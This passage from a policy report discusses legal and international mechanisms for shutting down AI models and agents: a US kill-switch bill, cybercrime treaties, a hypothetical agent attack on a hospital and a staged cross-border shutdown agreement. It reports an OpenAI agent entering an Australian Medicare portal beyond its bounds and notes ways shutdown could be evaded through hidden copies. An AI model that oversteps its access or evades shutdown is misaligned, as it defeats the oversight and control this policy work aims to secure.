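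A legal power to shut down data centres would apply regardless of which model was running or who had developed it, so it could reach rented GPUs that H.R. 9917 would miss. But if the power applied only to a whole building, using it could also cut off thousands of unrelated customers.

### Arguments for and against compulsion

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win customers. But if he is right, companies have a reason to build the controls without a law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gives a stronger reason for a mandate. He argues that nothing currently guarantees a company can stop a malfunctioning model, and OpenAI's slow shutdown in July supports his point.

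Paul's main objection is that a broad mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. The thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exclude most such products. But the bill also covers companies that operate "a system that incorporates" an expensive model, so it could cover a medical software company with enough revenue from such a system. Hospitals could also lose a tool if DHS halted the model behind it.

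TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses generally. The bill directs DHS to consider backup systems but doesn't guarantee customers a backup or any warning before a halt. Supporters can reasonably reply that a company can already shut down a model without warning, and that a law could at least require preparation.

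They also disagree about timing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that AI legislation can't be rushed, while Kennedy thinks another study would waste time Congress doesn't have. Congress could now require companies to list where their models run and practise stopping them, then take longer to decide when officials may order a halt. The lists and practice would be useful even if Congress never agreed on when officials could order one.

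DHS would also need enough skilled staff to use the power well. CISA would have to judge technical evidence within hours, possibly on a weekend, and then check that the company had complied. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in fiscal year 2027, along with protections for its staffing, but that money would also have to fund all its other work.

### What a mandate for all three layers would have to specify

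A law that covered inference providers, cloud GPU providers and endpoints would have to settle more than who holds the switch.

| Matter | What H.R. 9917 provides | What a law covering all three layers would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large companies that offer expensive models | Duties based on what a company controls (a model service, rented machines or a network), with lighter ones for small firms |
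| What they must be able to stop | A model, an account or a pattern of use | Also a single rented machine, a network connection and an agent on an endpoint |
| What triggers action | Four kinds of incident, outside testing | Human-directed attacks below the damage threshold, and tests that harm outsiders |
| How strong the evidence must be | A determination that an incident has occurred | A lower standard for brief, reversible measures than for a halt |
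| Who gives the order | DHS, after consulting two other officials | Deputies available at all hours, and a way for companies to verify an order |
| How quickly companies must act | Confirmation "as soon as practicable"; reports within 15 days | Separate deadlines in minutes or hours for urgent steps, and faster incident reports |
| What they must save and share | Weights and operating records | Cloud and endpoint records, with legal permission to pass on what identifies the attack |
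| How an order ends | Reconsideration and court review | An expiry date, restoration rules and an appeal for affected customers |
| Who bears the cost | No compensation for bystanders | Backup arrangements for critical services, and a rule on compensation |
| How anyone knows it works | Audits after an order | Regular drills, including copies running with other companies |

The same scheme would have to include identity checks on people who rent GPUs, so that a cloud company could match a shutdown order to a customer. Endpoints need different treatment, because most belong to people who have no reason to expect a government order. A law could require critical infrastructure operators to be able to isolate their machines, while leaving household devices to voluntary security software and court-approved clean-ups.

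The hardest choice is whether to exempt small hosts. An exemption would give attackers an obvious place to go, but a small company may be unable to afford staff on call day and night. One compromise would be to require every commercial host to have a working emergency contact and the ability to suspend a customer, but to require continuous monitoring and frequent drills only of larger hosts. DHS could then contact a small host when a victim or another provider identified an attack, even if the host had not noticed it.

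## International agreements and cross-border shutdown

The US government can't require a host in another country to have an emergency contact or suspend a customer. Attackers can spread an operation over several countries, so the victim's government often has to ask for help from other countries to stop it.

### An attack across four countries

Suppose a developer in one country publishes an open-weight model. A criminal in a second country rents a GPU server in a third, installs the model and an agent program on it, and tells the agent to attack a hospital in a fourth. At 02:00 on a Saturday, the hospital's staff find an intruder connecting from an IP address that belongs to the GPU company.

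The developer can explain how the model tends to behave but can't control the criminal's copy. The criminal's country could make an arrest, but the hospital's government doesn't yet know which country that is. The hospital's government should therefore approach the host country first, because the server is there and the GPU company has the customer's records.

A phone call is the fastest kind of request. Most countries have a national incident-response team that helps organisations under attack and exchanges warnings with teams abroad. The hospital's national team can call the team in the host country, which may well have a contact at the GPU company. The company can then isolate the server within minutes under its own terms of service. But these teams generally can't order a private company to act, and a small host may not answer over a weekend.

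| Channel | Usual wait | Can it preserve data? | Can it stop the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to the GPU company | Minutes to days | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |
| National incident-response teams | Hours to days | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |
| Budapest Convention contact network | Hours to days | Yes, by legal order | No |
| Mutual legal assistance | 6 to 24 months | Only if nobody has deleted it by then | In principle, but far too late |
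| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Not in force | Not yet | Not yet |

The wait for mutual legal assistance comes from a survey of governments. The others are rough estimates.

### What the cybercrime treaties can do

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime from 2001, requires each party to run a 24-hour contact point. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June. If the hospital's country and the host country are both parties, the hospital's police can ask the host country to make the GPU company keep its records for at least 60 days.

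The host country doesn't have to hand over data just because it has preserved it. But if it discovers that the operator connected through a company in another country, it must quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify that company, so the hospital's government knows where to send its next request.

To get the customer's name or the server's contents, the hospital's government normally needs mutual legal assistance, in which one country asks another to use its legal powers. Prosecutors write a request and have it translated. A central office in the host country checks it against local law, a court may have to approve it, and the GPU company then produces the data. In 2014 the convention's committee found that replies usually took 6 to 24 months.

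The same procedure is the closest thing to a power to shut down the server. The convention requires each party to let its authorities seize computer data or make it inaccessible on its own territory, and another party can ask them to do so. But the treaty was designed for gathering trial evidence, not for stopping an attack that might last only a few hours. Police can shut down servers in several countries at once when they have months to prepare, as they did in Operation Endgame.

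A later addition, the Second Protocol, would speed up obtaining data, but it does not cover stopping machines. Police could ask a foreign company directly for a customer's details, and governments would have to handle requests rapidly when somebody's life or safety was at significant and imminent risk. The emergency rule would cover an attack on the hospital's equipment, though probably not the theft of its payroll. In June 2026 the protocol had 48 signatories but only four parties (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia), one short of the five it needs to take effect.

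Countries that trust each other's courts can exchange information faster. An EU regulation that was due to apply from August 2026 gives companies ten days to answer a production order from another member state, or eight hours in an emergency.

The Budapest Convention's other weakness is its limited membership. China, Russia and India have never joined. As of June, South Korea and Malaysia, which both have large data centres, had been invited to join but were not yet parties.

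The UN Convention against Cybercrime could fill some of these gaps. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and provides for its own round-the-clock network and for sharing electronic evidence across borders, according to Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 96 signatories on 23 November 2026, including the European Union, China, Russia and India but not the United States. Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, noted after the Hanoi ceremony that the US government had not ruled out signing later.

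Global Initiative also expected the treaty to reach the 40 ratifications it needs before long, but thirteen months after the ceremony only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. No government can use the treaty to help the hospital yet, because it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* notes that negotiators are still drafting the rules for the treaty's meetings.

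Even once the treaty is in force, it may work unevenly. Azerbaijan will treat interference with data as a crime only if it causes serious harm, so it might refuse to help with an attack caught early. Vietnam says it will cooperate on the basis of reciprocity and its own law. Human rights groups worry that governments could use the treaty to demand data about dissidents, because it covers electronic evidence of any serious crime.

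### Criminals, runaway agents and governments

How a foreign government responds to the hospital's request depends largely on who is behind the attack.

Governments have the most reason to cooperate against criminals, and even rivals sometimes do. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said their countries' joint work against telecoms and online fraud had produced good results, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Agreements against criminals mainly need to work faster and cover more countries. But faster cooperation won't stop some governments from tolerating criminals who attack only foreigners.

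An agent outside anyone's control is a problem for every government, including that of the country where it started. Its operator may not know what it is doing, and the victim may mistake its actions for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agent entered an Australian Medicare portal, and the Australian government did not hear about it for 84 days, even though the United States and Australia are close allies. A government channel would not have helped until OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told someone.

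Suspicion between rival governments makes cross-border shutdown harder. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it wasn't attacking. The most persuasive way to show this would probably be to stop the agent while the victim watched its traffic end, then share the logs. Governments therefore need to agree on rapid notification and on what evidence to exchange, even if the logs reveal something about a model's abilities.

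Cooperation fails when the government receiving the request is running the attack, because it would have to investigate itself. The Budapest Convention also lets a party refuse a request that threatens its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. If Anthropic was right that GTG-1002 worked for the Chinese state, asking the Chinese government to preserve evidence would also have revealed to the operators what investigators knew. The victim's government can still ask the country that hosts a server used in the attack, provided that country isn't involved and is willing to offend the attacking government.

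Norms for state behaviour can't replace that cooperation, but they may limit the damage. In December 2015, UN members endorsed eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under these norms, governments should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers use their territory, and they should respond to appropriate requests for help when such infrastructure is under attack. That same month, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms also do not restrict most espionage, so they would not clearly have prohibited the GTG-1002 campaign.

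International norms are still useful to a government that wants to keep its own AI agents within bounds. An agent can't be relied on to recognise a hospital's backup generator as off limits, so its operators would need a fixed list of permitted targets, human approval before anything disruptive, and an automatic end date. Other governments can cite the norms when they impose sanctions or expose an operation.

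Rivals have an even stronger shared interest in protecting nuclear command systems. An agent sent to spy on a military network might accidentally spread to equipment that also carries missile warnings. The other side could read this as preparation for a first strike and have only minutes to decide how to respond.

Existing understandings don't quite cover this. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, but that doesn't keep AI agents out of the systems those humans rely on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how this would work or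 how anyone would monitor it. According to Centrum.cz, China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

A narrower promise to keep autonomous agents out of nuclear command systems would address the danger directly. Neither side could verify compliance in advance, but each could monitor its own systems, and neither would gain much from a breach that might start a nuclear war.

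### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Shortly afterwards, when Trump hosted Xi in Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and further talks on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council calls it AI and says "in November 2026".

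On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These descriptions include no obligation for either country to stop an agent.

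The announcements also left the practical details open. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, said the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to take up the definition of an incident, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The talks might settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if a country failed to report one.

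By early December there was no clear public sign that those talks had taken place, though officials may have met without announcing it. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives 27 November as the date for the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a separate meeting of leaders.

### A staged agreement

Governments could build up to cross-border shutdown in stages, starting with duties that cost little and are easy to check.

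| Stage | What each country agrees to | Incentive to cheat | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Keep technical and diplomatic staff on call at all hours | Ignoring calls about an embarrassing incident | Unannounced test calls, with published answer times |
| Common incident format | Report the same facts by the same deadline | Reporting late, or making a serious failure look minor | Comparison with victims' logs |
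| Emergency requests | Isolate a named machine for a short, fixed period | Targeting dissidents or business rivals; stalling to protect a useful attacker | Evidence with every request, automatic expiry and later review |
| Joint drills | Practise stopping a harmless agent across borders | Preparing specially for the test and hiding weaknesses | Surprise timing and outside observers |
| Verified shutdown | Prove that a model or cluster has stopped | Keeping a hidden copy or moving the work to undeclared chips | Inspections, power records and tamper-resistant logs |

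Contact points are the easiest measure to set up, because the UN has kept a directory of them since 2024. Getting governments to respond is harder. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Test calls would confirm that a line works, but they can't establish whether anyone will answer in a crisis.

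An incident report should be short enough to send within an hour. It could give the time, the addresses involved, the system under attack, the action requested and the evidence for it. Leaving out who was responsible would make it easier for a government to report an agent that had escaped from one of its own companies.

Honouring emergency requests would help the hospital most. Suppose the host country had promised to isolate any properly identified machine within an hour, for up to 24 hours, while preserving its contents. The attack would lose its model and tools that night. If the request was mistaken, the customer would lose a day's work. The host country would still apply its own law and could refuse a request that looked political.

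Countries have a reason to comply with shutdown requests, because one that ignores them can expect others to ignore its own. This incentive is weaker for a country with many data centres and few attacks from abroad, which would carry out many shutdowns for others and need few in return. It might want other members to share the cost of on-call staff and compensate customers whose machines were isolated by mistake.

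The annual talks between the US and Chinese armed forces are a partial precedent for shutdown drills. In these talks, the two sides review how they have followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The most recent talks were on 18–20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Both sides can see a ship that comes too close, but they may disagree about where an AI agent came from. A drill avoids that dispute because everyone knows who launched the agent, so observers can measure how long each country took to stop it.

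Verified shutdown is much more ambitious. Ansari suggests that international agreements could set up shared certification authorities and mutual recognition, so that one country would accept another's proof that a control works. This might suit commercial data centres that already admit auditors. But Ansari's mechanisms all fall short when a highly capable state runs the service, and inspectors can't check an undeclared military cluster. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The earlier stages don't depend on a treaty, so governments could start on them now.

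### The sovereignty objection

Countries that rely on American models have reason to distrust any cross-border shutdown arrangement. The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 also cut off foreign customers, whose governments had no say. If the US government later asked those governments to help enforce a shutdown, they would want to know whether it was responding to an attack or pursuing trade policy.

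A government that fears being cut off from foreign AI models could move important services to open-weight models on domestic servers, where neither foreign authorities nor the developer could shut them down. This may make AI-driven attacks harder to interrupt.

An agreement could reduce that fear by requiring that requests go to the host country's government, which would decide under its own law, and that any country whose critical services depend on the system receive advance notice. It should also rule out emergency requests made for commercial reasons.

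The US–China dialogue is tied to trade talks because it runs under the trade consultation mechanism. UDN reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September session. The US issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips days before Trump and Xi met in November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test relations. Either government could stop answering incident calls to gain leverage in a dispute over chips or tariffs, so the channel would be safer if it were run by technical agencies that keep working when trade talks break down.
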